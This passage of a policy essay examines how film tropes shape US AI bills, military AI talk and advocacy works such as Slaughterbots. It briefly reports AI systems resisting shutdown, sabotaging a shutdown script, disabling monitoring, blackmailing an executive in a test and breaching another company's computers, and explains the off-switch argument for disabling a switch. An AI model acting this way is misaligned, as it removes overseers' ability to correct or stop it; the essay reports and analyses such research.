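| A robot body | An actor can play it | Software can do harm through networks, money and people it persuades |
| Malice | Hatred explains the villain | The system wants something else, and people are in the way |
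| Awakening consciousness | The danger starts at a clear moment | Skill at reaching goals is enough, whether or not the system feels anything |
| A single villain | The heroes need one opponent | Many copies, or many companies' systems, could act at once |
| A visible battle | The story needs a climax | A capable system would hide its aims until it could win |
| An off switch that works | The heroes need something to reach | The system has a reason to keep running, and switching off one copy may leave others |

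Researchers disagree about some of the last column. Nick Bostrom thought one system might pull far ahead of the rest, which is closer to fiction's single villain. Others expect people to gradually hand over decisions to many systems, without a battle.

Some fiction also gets more right than the table suggests. The Entity in *Mission: Impossible* works mainly by deceiving people. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) dismissed the robot uprising in *The Terminator* as irrational but thought the AIs in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Ex Machina* were subtler and more believable. Eden mainly complained that critics attacked film plots instead of the researchers' argument, and sometimes attributed those plots to writers who had explicitly rejected them.

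### Why neither hatred nor consciousness is necessary

Eden summarised the researchers' position as a risk from indifference rather than malevolence. An AI could harm people while pursuing some other goal, just as a company that dams a river can kill fish without meaning to. Sam Altman repeated this point from Bostrom in 2015.

An AI also doesn't need to be conscious to protect itself. A chess program protects its king because losing the king means losing the game, and nobody thinks the program is afraid. In 2008, six years before Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems would tend to protect themselves for a similar reason, whatever their goals.

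Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues at Berkeley worked out a simple version in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a robot built to help its owner is considering an action that has a 60% chance of gaining the owner 10 points and a 40% chance of losing the owner 10. Only the owner knows which would happen.

- If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
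- If it waits, the owner allows the good action and presses the switch to stop the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best by waiting and leaving the switch alone. Now suppose it is certain that the action is worth 10. Acting gives 10, and waiting can't give more. If the owner presses the switch by mistake one time in ten, waiting gives only 9, so the robot gains by disabling the switch. The result depends on how sure the robot is that it already knows what its owner wants, not on fear, hatred or awareness.

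There is some evidence that language models can resist shutdown, even though companies don't build them to do these sums and a trained model may have no fixed goal to protect. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gave models maths problems and warned them that a script would shut the computer down partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs, despite being instructed to allow the shutdown. The set-up was artificial and the rate was low. One plausible explanation is that training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks, a less dramatic motive than films usually give AI.

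### Sherman's list

Rep. Sherman's office has published a summary of the AI Research and Threat Assessment Act that gives no bill number. The bill would have NIST look for ways to detect and prevent "self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication" and any other sign that an AI is setting its own goals.

In *Making AI a Tool for Good*, a House speech, Sherman (2024) wanted research on preventing "self-awareness, ambition, survival instinct, volition". That sounds like a description of HAL, but there is little sign that he took it from a film or from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He mentioned no film, and the book came out nine months after the speech. He said that if someone threatened to smash a computer and sell its parts, the computer would calmly work out what the parts were worth, whereas a cockroach runs from a shoe.

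The cockroach illustrates self-preservation but doesn't fit the rest of the list, because it flees without ambition and, as far as anyone knows, without self-awareness. A monitor that looked for self-awareness would miss it. The computer example was already out of date, because the day before the speech OpenAI had published tests of its o1 model by the safety lab Apollo Research. The model tried to disable its monitoring in about 5% of runs where it had a strong goal and learned that it would be shut down.

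Sherman's sense of urgency has changed more than his wording. In the speech he expected AI to remain a tool "for the next quarter century at least", while the bill's summary cites predictions that AI will surpass human intelligence within a few years. Yet the sums he mentions have shrunk. In 2024 he asked for 1% of what the world was spending to make AI more powerful. He put that spending in the trillions, so 1% would be more than $10 billion, thousands of times the "few million" he now mentions.

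In June 2026 Sherman tried to get similar language into the defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year. The House Rules Committee picks which amendments to such a bill get a vote, and Sherman submitted at least two. One, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), repeated the list from his summary as a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion that binds nobody. Another, also U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would have widened one of the bill's definitions and used more technical terms. It changed self-preservation to "self-preservation as an instrumental strategy", which is Omohundro's point, added "shutdown avoidance", and expanded ambition to include misalignment, hacking and deception.

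Self-awareness remained as "one or more indicator properties of self awareness". The phrase "indicator properties" probably comes from a 2023 report by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, who used it for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. Sherman's examples included the ability to keep and use "an internal model of itself over time". An assistant that stores notes about its own limitations might qualify, so the definition could cover many harmless products.

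### Krishnamoorthi's promise

The only public wording of Krishnamoorthi's AGI Safety Act seems to come from his remarks at the June 2025 hearing. Transformer quotes its two main phrases as "aligned with human values" and "laws that apply to humans". The LessWrong post *You get to help the AGI Safety Act in Congress* noted soon afterwards that he had not yet introduced the bill, and no bill of that name seems to have followed.

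Researchers have used "value alignment" for years to mean making an AI's goals match people's, and the phrase owes nothing to *The Matrix*. It is hard to apply as a legal duty because people's values conflict and there is no accepted test for whether an AI shares them. Requiring proof would therefore amount to banning AGI, and accepting a company's word instead would change very little.

The second phrase resembles Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, although many of his robot stories are about those laws going wrong. Legal scholars have made a similar proposal. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break certain laws, even when their users order them to. But many human laws depend on what a person intended and rely on the threat of prison, so Krishnamoorthi's drafters would have to decide what intent and punishment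 mean for a machine.

### Lieu and Moran's switch

The AI Kill Switch Act is the most developed of the three. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. It would apply only to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. Solender described the bill more broadly, as requiring a human-activated "kill switch" in any AI system. The draft uses "kill switch" only in its title and doesn't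 use "human-activated".

The homeland security secretary could order a slowdown or a shutdown after a "covered incident". One kind is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, a lower threshold than in the FRONTIER Act, Jay Obernolte's bill with Lori Trahan. Even without deaths or damage, an incident would be covered if a system interfered with a lawful order to shut down, hid "a capability, intention, or action" from a monitor, or pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend (a "loss-of-control scenario"). Companies would have 15 days to report an incident and could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

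These are mostly researchers' terms. Senator Josh Hawley had used "loss-of-control scenario" the year before, in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, so Lieu and Moran may have taken the phrase from another bill.

The public case for the bill sounded more like a film. In a press release, Rep. Ted Lieu's office said that an OpenAI model "went rogue" and hacked into Hugging Face, and that the bill addressed the problems this caused. The draft does not use the word "rogue" and might not have covered the breach. A covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", but this one began in OpenAI's own evaluation. The duties also apply to technology that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released the model involved. The draft might therefore not have applied even if, as a lawyer could argue, the agent left the test when it reached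 another company's computers. DW similarly said in July that a kill switch would not stop a product still in testing.

The exemption may have a sensible purpose, because companies would test less if every alarming result counted as an incident. But it leaves a gap at the stage when researchers know least about a model. The switch is also limited, because a developer can stop a model on computers it controls but not a copy running elsewhere. The drafters evidently saw part of this problem, since they count a system's unauthorised access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) as a loss of control.

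| Bill and status | Wording | Echo of fiction | Technical source | Would different words change what is funded or required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman: summary published | "self-awareness" | Strong, the machine that wakes up | Partial, from research on consciousness and on models that recognise tests | Yes, grants could go to the wrong research |
| Sherman | "ambition" | Strong, the machine as tyrant | Research on AI that seeks power | Probably, as NIST would have to define it |
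| Sherman | "self-preservation", "self-replication" | Some, as with HAL | Omohundro's argument; tests of shutdown and copying | Not much |
| Krishnamoorthi: announced in 2025 | "aligned with human values" | Weak | Research on value alignment | Yes, it could mean a ban or almost nothing |
| Krishnamoorthi | "laws that apply to humans" | Some, as with Asimov | Legal work on law-following AI | Yes, many laws depend on intent |
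| Lieu–Moran: in committee | "Kill Switch" | Strong | Emergency stops on machinery | No, the title creates no duty |
| Lieu–Moran | "technical capability" to stop or shut down | Weak | How companies run models | Yes, this is the main duty |
| Lieu–Moran | "loss-of-control scenario" | Some, as with rogue AI | AI safety research; Hawley's bill | Yes, it helps decide when officials can act |

Lieu and Moran's bill uses cinematic language in its title and press release, where it does no harm, but Sherman's uses it in the instructions to NIST. An official there could sensibly read "self-awareness" as a model's ability to tell when someone is testing it, which matters a great deal for safety. The official could also take it to mean consciousness and fund years of work on whether machines have experiences, without learning anything about whether they will obey.

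### *The Terminator* at the Pentagon

In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", the problem of what happens when a machine that can kill also has artificial intelligence. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, summarises the case against such talk. Defence officials use film references as an easy way to explain the stakes, but picturing war between Terminators may hide more practical uses of AI, such as processing and analysing data and supporting decisions.

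Those uses can be deadly. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone footage with software. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army disputed this account and said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence.

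If Abraham's sources were right, a human made every decision, so a rule against machines that kill on their own would have changed nothing. Yet that is the rule officials usually propose. Vance told Air Force graduates that people must make life-and-death decisions, and Scott Bessent said much the same of Trump and Xi. A better rule for decision-support software would cover how long the person has to decide, what evidence they see and how often the software is wrong.

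It is unclear whether *The Terminator* is to blame for commanders talking more readily about distant robots than about targeting software they already use, since they have their own reasons to do so. Selva used the phrase "Terminator conundrum" while arguing that people should stay in charge, and in 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for all its uses of AI, including routine ones.

Congress did not mention robots when it asked the Pentagon to consider more advanced AI in the defence bill for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes the provision, which calls for a panel of senior leaders to study what AGI would mean for the military.

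### Do stories of doom narrow the options?

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) argues more broadly that stories about AI risk lead governments to see fewer choices than they have. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three manifestos: one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work; one from Marc Andreessen, the investor whose firm hosted Vance's speech to workers in March 2025; and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute that studies AI's present harms to marginalised people. They examined each text's vision of the future, whose interests came first, the expectations of science and how much people could still change.

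They concluded that all three treat the future as more or less fixed unless everyone adopts the writer's own remedy. Yudkowsky's institute wants a global "off switch" for the development of superintelligence, which it presents as the only alternative to dying. Andreessen expects markets to solve everything if governments don't interfere, and associates critics with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*. DAIR expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities take control of it.

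Oldenburg and Papyshev see the same habit in law. They criticize President Biden's executive order for treating the amount of computing as a measure of danger, and the EU's AI Act for sorting systems into risk categories in advance. They would prefer that officials continually monitor how systems behave in use and adjust the rules.

Their evidence for the influence of stories is thin. They read one text from each group, none of them fiction. They acknowledge that it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out. Their own example of the UK's AI Security Institute, which works on catastrophic risks as well as bias and misuse, is hard to reconcile with a general narrowing. Someone could also consider the other policies and still conclude that stopping is the right one.

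Lieu and Moran's bill is a useful test because its title suggests the starkest choice, which Lieu argues against in *AI already too powerful*. Earlier in 2026, the Commerce Department had used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities, and Lieu complained that officials had no option between "do nothing" and a shutdown with worldwide effects. The bill would have officials consider slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version. Each year, the secretary would also update which companies and systems the bill covers. These provisions are fairly close to what Oldenburg and Papyshev want.

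The omissions shared by all three bills show more sign of narrowing. Their sponsors mostly treat the danger as something inside a machine, as a film does. The bills would do little about competition that pushes companies to cut corners, or about a country that slowly comes to depend on systems it can't safely switch off. Lieu and Moran's bill comes closest to addressing these problems, because it would require officials to weigh the risk that a shutdown disrupts critical infrastructure.

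The best reply to this criticism is that an inaccurate picture can still lead to a useful safeguard. *WarGames* was implausible in several ways, but it led Reagan to ask a good question. Being able to shut down a model quickly helps a company whether the problem is a rogue AI, a software fault or a criminal with a stolen account. Lieu and Moran's bill explicitly covers ordinary lawbreaking by users, so a shutdown switch would be worth having even if no AI ever resisted it.

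The reply works less well when officials have to recognise the danger before they can act. If they look for a conscious machine, they may ignore a dangerous one that isn't conscious. But Sherman's bill would fund research into better ways to detect AI that conceals its intentions, and that money could matter more than the bill's vocabulary. Lieu and Moran's bill would make companies report such AI, which nobody can yet detect reliably, but it provides no research grants to improve the methods.

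## Films and books made to persuade officials

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran gave their bill a title that sounds like a film's but kept its legal duties technical. Campaigners who make films and books to change policy face a harder choice about how dramatic to be, because officials won't finish a dull story but may dismiss a gripping one as science fiction.

### Campaigners who avoided *The Terminator*

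The campaign against autonomous weapons faced this problem years before most politicians had heard of superintelligence. For a study published in 2016, Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners in depth and observed their main events as a participant. Other scholars had asserted that popular culture affects global policy, but few had investigated whether it does.

*The SkyNet factor*, a 2014 article for general readers in Good Authority, describes how the campaign against autonomous weapons began. Scientists started raising the alarm about six years before a coalition led by Human Rights Watch took up the cause in 2013. The disarmament groups they first asked for help turned them down because of the hype around these weapons, fearing that people would think the issue was science fiction or accuse the groups of whipping up Hollywood-style fears. This is unusually direct evidence that the association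 with science fiction can keep people quiet out of embarrassment, though it held back campaigners rather than officials.

The campaigners adopted the nickname "killer robots", which the press was already using. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of such campaigns, explained the tactic with a line from *Game of Thrones*: "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor". They used the phrase in press releases, but with governments they talked about "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control". Their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham.

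In May 2014 delegates from 87 countries spoke at a UN meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Carpenter reports that no campaigner mentioned the Terminator or RoboCop from the floor. The speakers who brought up science fiction were trying to discredit the campaign against the weapons. Nils Melzer, an expert from a Geneva policy centre, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective instead of "demonizing" the weapons.

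Carpenter was defending the campaigners against a charge of scaremongering, and they had a clear incentive to describe their tactics to her favourably. Her claim about who mentioned the Terminator in front of diplomats is easier to check. If she is right, avoiding the films did little to protect the campaigners, because their opponents could still bring up the films.

### *Slaughterbots*

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had warned about AI with Stephen Hawking in 2014, became involved in the issue through a letter from Human Rights Watch. Russell (2022) recalls that the letter raised the possibility of robots targeting children holding toy guns, and that he first suggested a code of conduct for computer scientists. He told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2017 that he and his colleagues were failing to explain the danger to the public or to "the people in power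 who make decisions" (Crowder, 2017).

Russell gave the example of a meeting with a very senior Defense Department official, who told him "with a straight face" that experts saw no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet. Russell had not been worried about that. He concluded that if this official had misunderstood, nearly everyone else probably had too, and that a film would make the real concern clear.

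Stuart Russell wrote a one-page outline for *Slaughterbots*, a film lasting just under eight minutes. A production company turned the outline into a script, and the Future of Life Institute paid for the film. In it, the head of a fictional company shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and blasts a hole in a dummy's skull. Unknown people then use the drones to kill members of Congress and student activists. Russell appears at the end to say that the technology already exists and only needs to be put together.

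The film was meant to show that software removes a limit on the scale of drone attacks. One person can pilot only so many drones, so killing thousands of people would take a lot of pilots. With software in their place, in Russell's words, "you can have as much death as you want". He thought a wartime crash programme could build such a weapon in under two years.

Russell released the film in November 2017 and presented it at an event that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots hosted during UN talks in Geneva, according to Big Think. The campaigners had kept film references out of their speeches in 2014, but now they were showing diplomats science fiction. Russell's attitude was similarly mixed. He refuses interviews unless the publication agrees not to illustrate them with a Terminator, which Fortson found a little ironic.

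#### Scharre's objections

Paul Scharre had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and now worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) he wrote that the film "works great" as propaganda but fails as an argument for a ban, and called it "very much science fiction". Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions he objected to:

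- governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction
- nobody will have an effective defence against them
- governments will be unable to keep them from terrorists
- terrorists will be able to launch large coordinated attacks.

Scharre pointed out that chicken wire could stop the drones in the film. He also doubted that a ban would cover them, since they pick their victims quite precisely. The film fits poorly with the campaign's first legal argument, which was that robots could not tell soldiers from civilians, because its drones are frightening for their ability to tell people apart.

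Russell and three colleagues replied in January 2018 that many experts found it plausible that such weapons could kill on a massive scale. They added that history did not support the claim that a ban would be useless. Russell had already given Crowder the example of chemical weapons, saying that their recipes are on the internet but a treaty has kept anyone from mass-producing them. Scharre answered in CNAS (2018) that the two sides largely agreed about what was technically possible but disagreed about how governments and other institutions would react.

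Russell and Scharre agreed more than the titles of their articles suggest. Russell told Crowder that anyone making a few dozen drones might as well fly them by hand, so he too thought that the mass killings in the film required large-scale production. Scharre (2018), in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, expected more drone attacks by armed groups and cited a recent attack by 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria. The main question was whether governments would build these weapons in huge numbers and then lose control of them. The film skips that step, as a short film probably has to, but a diplomat would most need to think about it.

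Scharre was also uneasy about how much films had shaped the debate. ICDS (2018) quotes him wondering in his book whether people would fear these weapons at all if James Cameron had never made *The Terminator*.

#### Looking for an effect on the talks

The 2017 talks ended with an agreement to keep talking. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, supported a ban, while France and Germany won little support for a milder declaration. Diplomats usually prepare such positions before a meeting, so a film released to coincide with this one came too late to have shaped them. Russell thought progress had been satisfactory, but when Crowder asked him about the talks, he did not credit the film with any of it.

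In April 2018 a government body, the Swiss Drones and Robotics Centre, responded to *Slaughterbots* by setting off a three-gram explosive charge against a model of a head. It concluded that a person would be very unlikely to survive. Like Reagan's question about *WarGames*, the test was meant to find out whether something shown in a film could really happen. But Scharre had not denied that a small charge could kill someone, and the test did not address his four assumptions.

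Andrew Yang linked to the film on Twitter while running for the Democratic presidential nomination and calling for a global ban on killer robots. It isn't clear whether he supported a ban before he saw the film.

Russell's research centre, CHAI, measured the success of *Slaughterbots* by publicity. Its *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017) mentions a vast amount of media coverage and discussion at think tanks, naming CNAS, where Scharre worked. By that measure, even a hostile article counts as a success. The film had more than two million views within six weeks, and a 2021 sequel passed two million in about a week. Future of Life Institute's *Special Newsletter Slaughterbots Sequel* (2021) promoted the sequel alongside a call from the International Committee of the Red Cross for binding rules. The Red Cross's support may have mattered more to diplomats than the number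 of views.

### Saying "extinction" out loud

Russell warned about something engineers could nearly build. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put human extinction in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, although people in AI policy had often advised talking about nearer-term harms, such as job losses or terrorists using chatbots.

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares gives four reasons to talk about extinction openly. People can tell when someone is arguing from a concern that isn't their main one. Officials respond better to frank talk about superintelligence than to the alternatives. Solving deepfakes or bioterrorism would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence. And there may be too little time to persuade people gradually.

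The second reason is the only one based on how officials behave, and the evidence for it is mostly private. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares recalls a dinner at which he urged the guests to speak their minds. The boldest suggestion was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. An elected official replied that their own worry was superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. In the online material for the book, an official gives almost the same reply, but to people worried about terrorists. If both accounts describe the same dinner, the details changed between them. Soares does not name the official, so nobody else can check either account.

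Soares also discussed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made AI companies file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be more explicit about extinction and to ask for stronger rules. The legislature weakened and passed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought it had been too timid, because asking for annual reports about something that might kill everyone looks suspicious. He said Ted Cruz and JD Vance had not understood that the issue was extinction, and quoted them treating AI regulation as a threat to competition. He admitted that he and the drafter had each used the same events to support their own view.

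The autumn of 2026 was a better test of Soares's view that timid talk causes suspicion. Jacob Coxon and his colleagues spoke about extinction as bluntly as Soares could have wished, but Cruz still suspected the companies of rent-seeking.

### Seven national security professionals

Soares's most striking evidence is a count. He thought the team had approached only seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and the seventh had no time. The five were probably these former officials and advisers, whose comments appear in the book's online material:

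- Fiona Hill, a former senior director on the National Security Council, who called it "a serious book in every respect" and a plea to step back from self-annihilation
- Jon Wolfsthal, a nuclear weapons adviser to President Obama, who found the case for extinction "compelling"
- R.P. Eddy, another former National Security Council director, who called it a warning but said he would "keep betting on humanity"
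- Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary of homeland security, who said the issue demanded attention
- Emma Sky, a former adviser to the American commander in Iraq, who called it essential reading.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, doubted that AI was on course to cause human extinction, but acknowledged that his doubt might reflect a failure of imagination. He thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration.

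Five out of seven is a good response, but the praise doesn't show that the book persuaded them. Of the five, Wolfsthal comes closest to saying that he accepts the book's conclusion, while Spaulding's comment could have come from someone who thought extinction unlikely but worth discussing. Nobody recorded what any of them believed before reading it, but a member of the book's team gave some indication in the comments on *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an announcement from the authors' institute. The commenter had expected Shanahan and Spaulding to disagree with the book and Eddy to agree, and hadn't known enough about Wolfsthal to guess. So choosing sympathetic readers doesn't explain all the endorsements, though it may explain Eddy's.

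Seven people is also a very small sample. Even if the team had picked them at random, five favourable replies would be consistent with anywhere from about 29% to 96% of such people praising the book. But the team chose people whose endorsement would help. Soares acknowledges some of the filtering. He says that most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and that a table in which the team tried to record every approach "quickly devolved into chaos".

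Other people who repeated the count drew stronger conclusions from it than Soares had. The blog Bayesian Investor quoted the figures as evidence that influential national security professionals "seem to have mostly decided" that the topic needed publicity.

A larger survey, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST)'s *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), gives a different impression of what worries these professionals. The Future of Life Institute supported the project that produced it. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 96% of respondents agreed that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. More than a third called the lack of international norms for military AI "extremely concerning", a rating that no other risk received. These answers are about how armed forces use AI, and don't show how many respondents would endorse a book about extinction.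 Respondents also complained of a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials", a gap that a popular book might fill.

All five strong endorsements came from people who had left government. In June 2025 Soares wrote that members of Congress had praised the book privately but none would do so publicly. Brad Sherman later did, but he was already mostly convinced.

Yudkowsky and colleagues put Wolfsthal's comment first on the book's praise page, followed by those of the actor Mark Ruffalo and the economist Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve. Bernanke's endorsement came through someone helping with the book, who was in a weekly online board-games group with a childhood friend whose father was a prominent economist. The friend passed the book on. The helper doubted that the endorsements showed a change in elite opinion, and guessed that the book would have received much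 the same ones in 2021.

### Reviewers and the word "cult"

Some reviewers thought the book belonged with science fiction. Lee Konstantinou, a novelist and English professor, subtitled his review "AI doomerism as fan fiction". The comparison was an easy one because Yudkowsky had written a 660,000-word Harry Potter novel to spread his ideas about reasoning. Konstantinou also reports harsher verdicts in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*. The philosopher Émile Torres called Yudkowsky a "techno-cult leader", Adam Becker wrote in The Atlantic that worrying about extinction could be enjoyable escapism, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus feared that the authors were accidentally advertising the companies' products.

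Konstantinou thought it would be a mistake to dismiss the authors, and his main objection is to their reasoning. They argue that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power, but he thinks they wrongly treat seeking some power as seeking all of it. Wanting to cross a street doesn't make a person want to conquer the city, even if conquest would make crossing slightly easier. The authors would probably reply that a superintelligence might find the city very easy to conquer, so the dispute depends on how difficult conquest would be, which nobody can yet measure.

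He was less impressed by the middle of the book, a story in which an AI called Sable gathers money and power and then engineers a virus. The authors say only the story's ending is a prediction. They included the story to help readers imagine how people could lose, but he found it "simultaneously baroque and thin".

Other readers wanted more evidence. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expressed disappointment that the book lacked a detailed account of how modern AI works and why current safety methods would fail. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a similar complaint, though they were answering critics who said that their own work would destroy the world. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* responded most sensibly to the personal attacks, arguing that only the truth of the book's claim matters. Neither calling Yudkowsky a cult leader nor citing Hill's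 approval shows whether that claim is true. But an official with no time to read the book may have little besides such attacks and endorsements to judge it by.

### *The AI Doc*

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* uses interviews rather than an invented future. Daniel Roher, who had directed the documentary *Navalny*, made it with Charlie Tyrell while both were expecting children. Silverstein (2026), in *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, reports that the team spoke to about 140 people before filming interviews with more than 40 of them. These included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg declined.

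The film presents warnings of extinction alongside promises that AI will make this the best time in history to have a child. It also covers harms that have already happened, including suicides linked to ChatGPT, deepfake abuse and the environmental impact of data centres. This makes it hard to accuse Roher of making up a plot, and someone who doubts one danger can still take another seriously. But a politician could come away with almost any view. Roher said it was "really a film about my family", and it ends with the question of what people are going to do about AI, which is much less specific than a call for a treaty.

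People can make a documentary sound like fiction when they retell it. Silverstein writes that one AI system in the film blackmailed a chief executive "because it feared it would be replaced". The blackmail happened in a real safety test, but the fear is an interpretation that makes the system sound like HAL, the fictional computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

The film premiered at the Sundance festival on 27 January 2026 and reached American cinemas on 27 March, according to Focus Features' *The AI Doc* (2026). That evening The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, showed it at a cinema in Georgetown, Washington. The programme in the group's *Screening of THE AI DOC* lists a discussion with its policy director and two other campaigners, but no official. Silverstein doesn't mention any officials at the premiere either. Somebody from Congress may well have seen the film that spring, but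 neither account names an official who says it affected them. The evidence is weaker than for President Biden and *Mission: Impossible*, where an aide described his reaction.

### What the makers counted

| Work | Form | Main messengers | Danger | Results the makers pointed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Slaughterbots* | Short fiction with a scientist's appeal at the end | An invented executive, then Russell | Mass killing by small drones | Press coverage and think-tank discussion |
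| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Argument with a fictional story in the middle | The authors, backed by former officials and celebrities | Human extinction | Endorsements, pre-orders, private conversations |
| *The AI Doc* | Documentary | Heads of AI companies, researchers and critics | Extinction and present harms | None mentioned in Silverstein's account of the premiere |

*Slaughterbots* was easier to argue with because it showed a specific danger. Scharre could examine its assumptions and suggest chicken wire as a defense against the drones, and a diplomat could learn something from the exchange. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can't predict how extinction would happen, which is honest but leaves critics with less to test, and some critics criticized the authors instead. *The AI Doc* may be the hardest to dismiss as science fiction, since the people describing the danger run AI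 companies, but it calls for the least action from officials.

None of these results shows that an official changed a position. Soares came closest to setting a testable goal. In June 2025 he wrote that there was "a real chance" that politicians would be taking extinction seriously by the end of the year. The book's website listed politicians' statements about superintelligence from that summer, but the book didn't go on sale until September, so it could have influenced them only through advance copies.

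The book's team could have tested whether the book influenced members of Congress. It had only a limited number of advance copies, and could have drawn lots to decide which congressional offices got one, then compared what members with and without copies said and did before publication. Many members would not have read the book, and with so few copies the comparison could have detected only a large effect. It would still have been better evidence than seven replies from people chosen because their names would look good on the cover.
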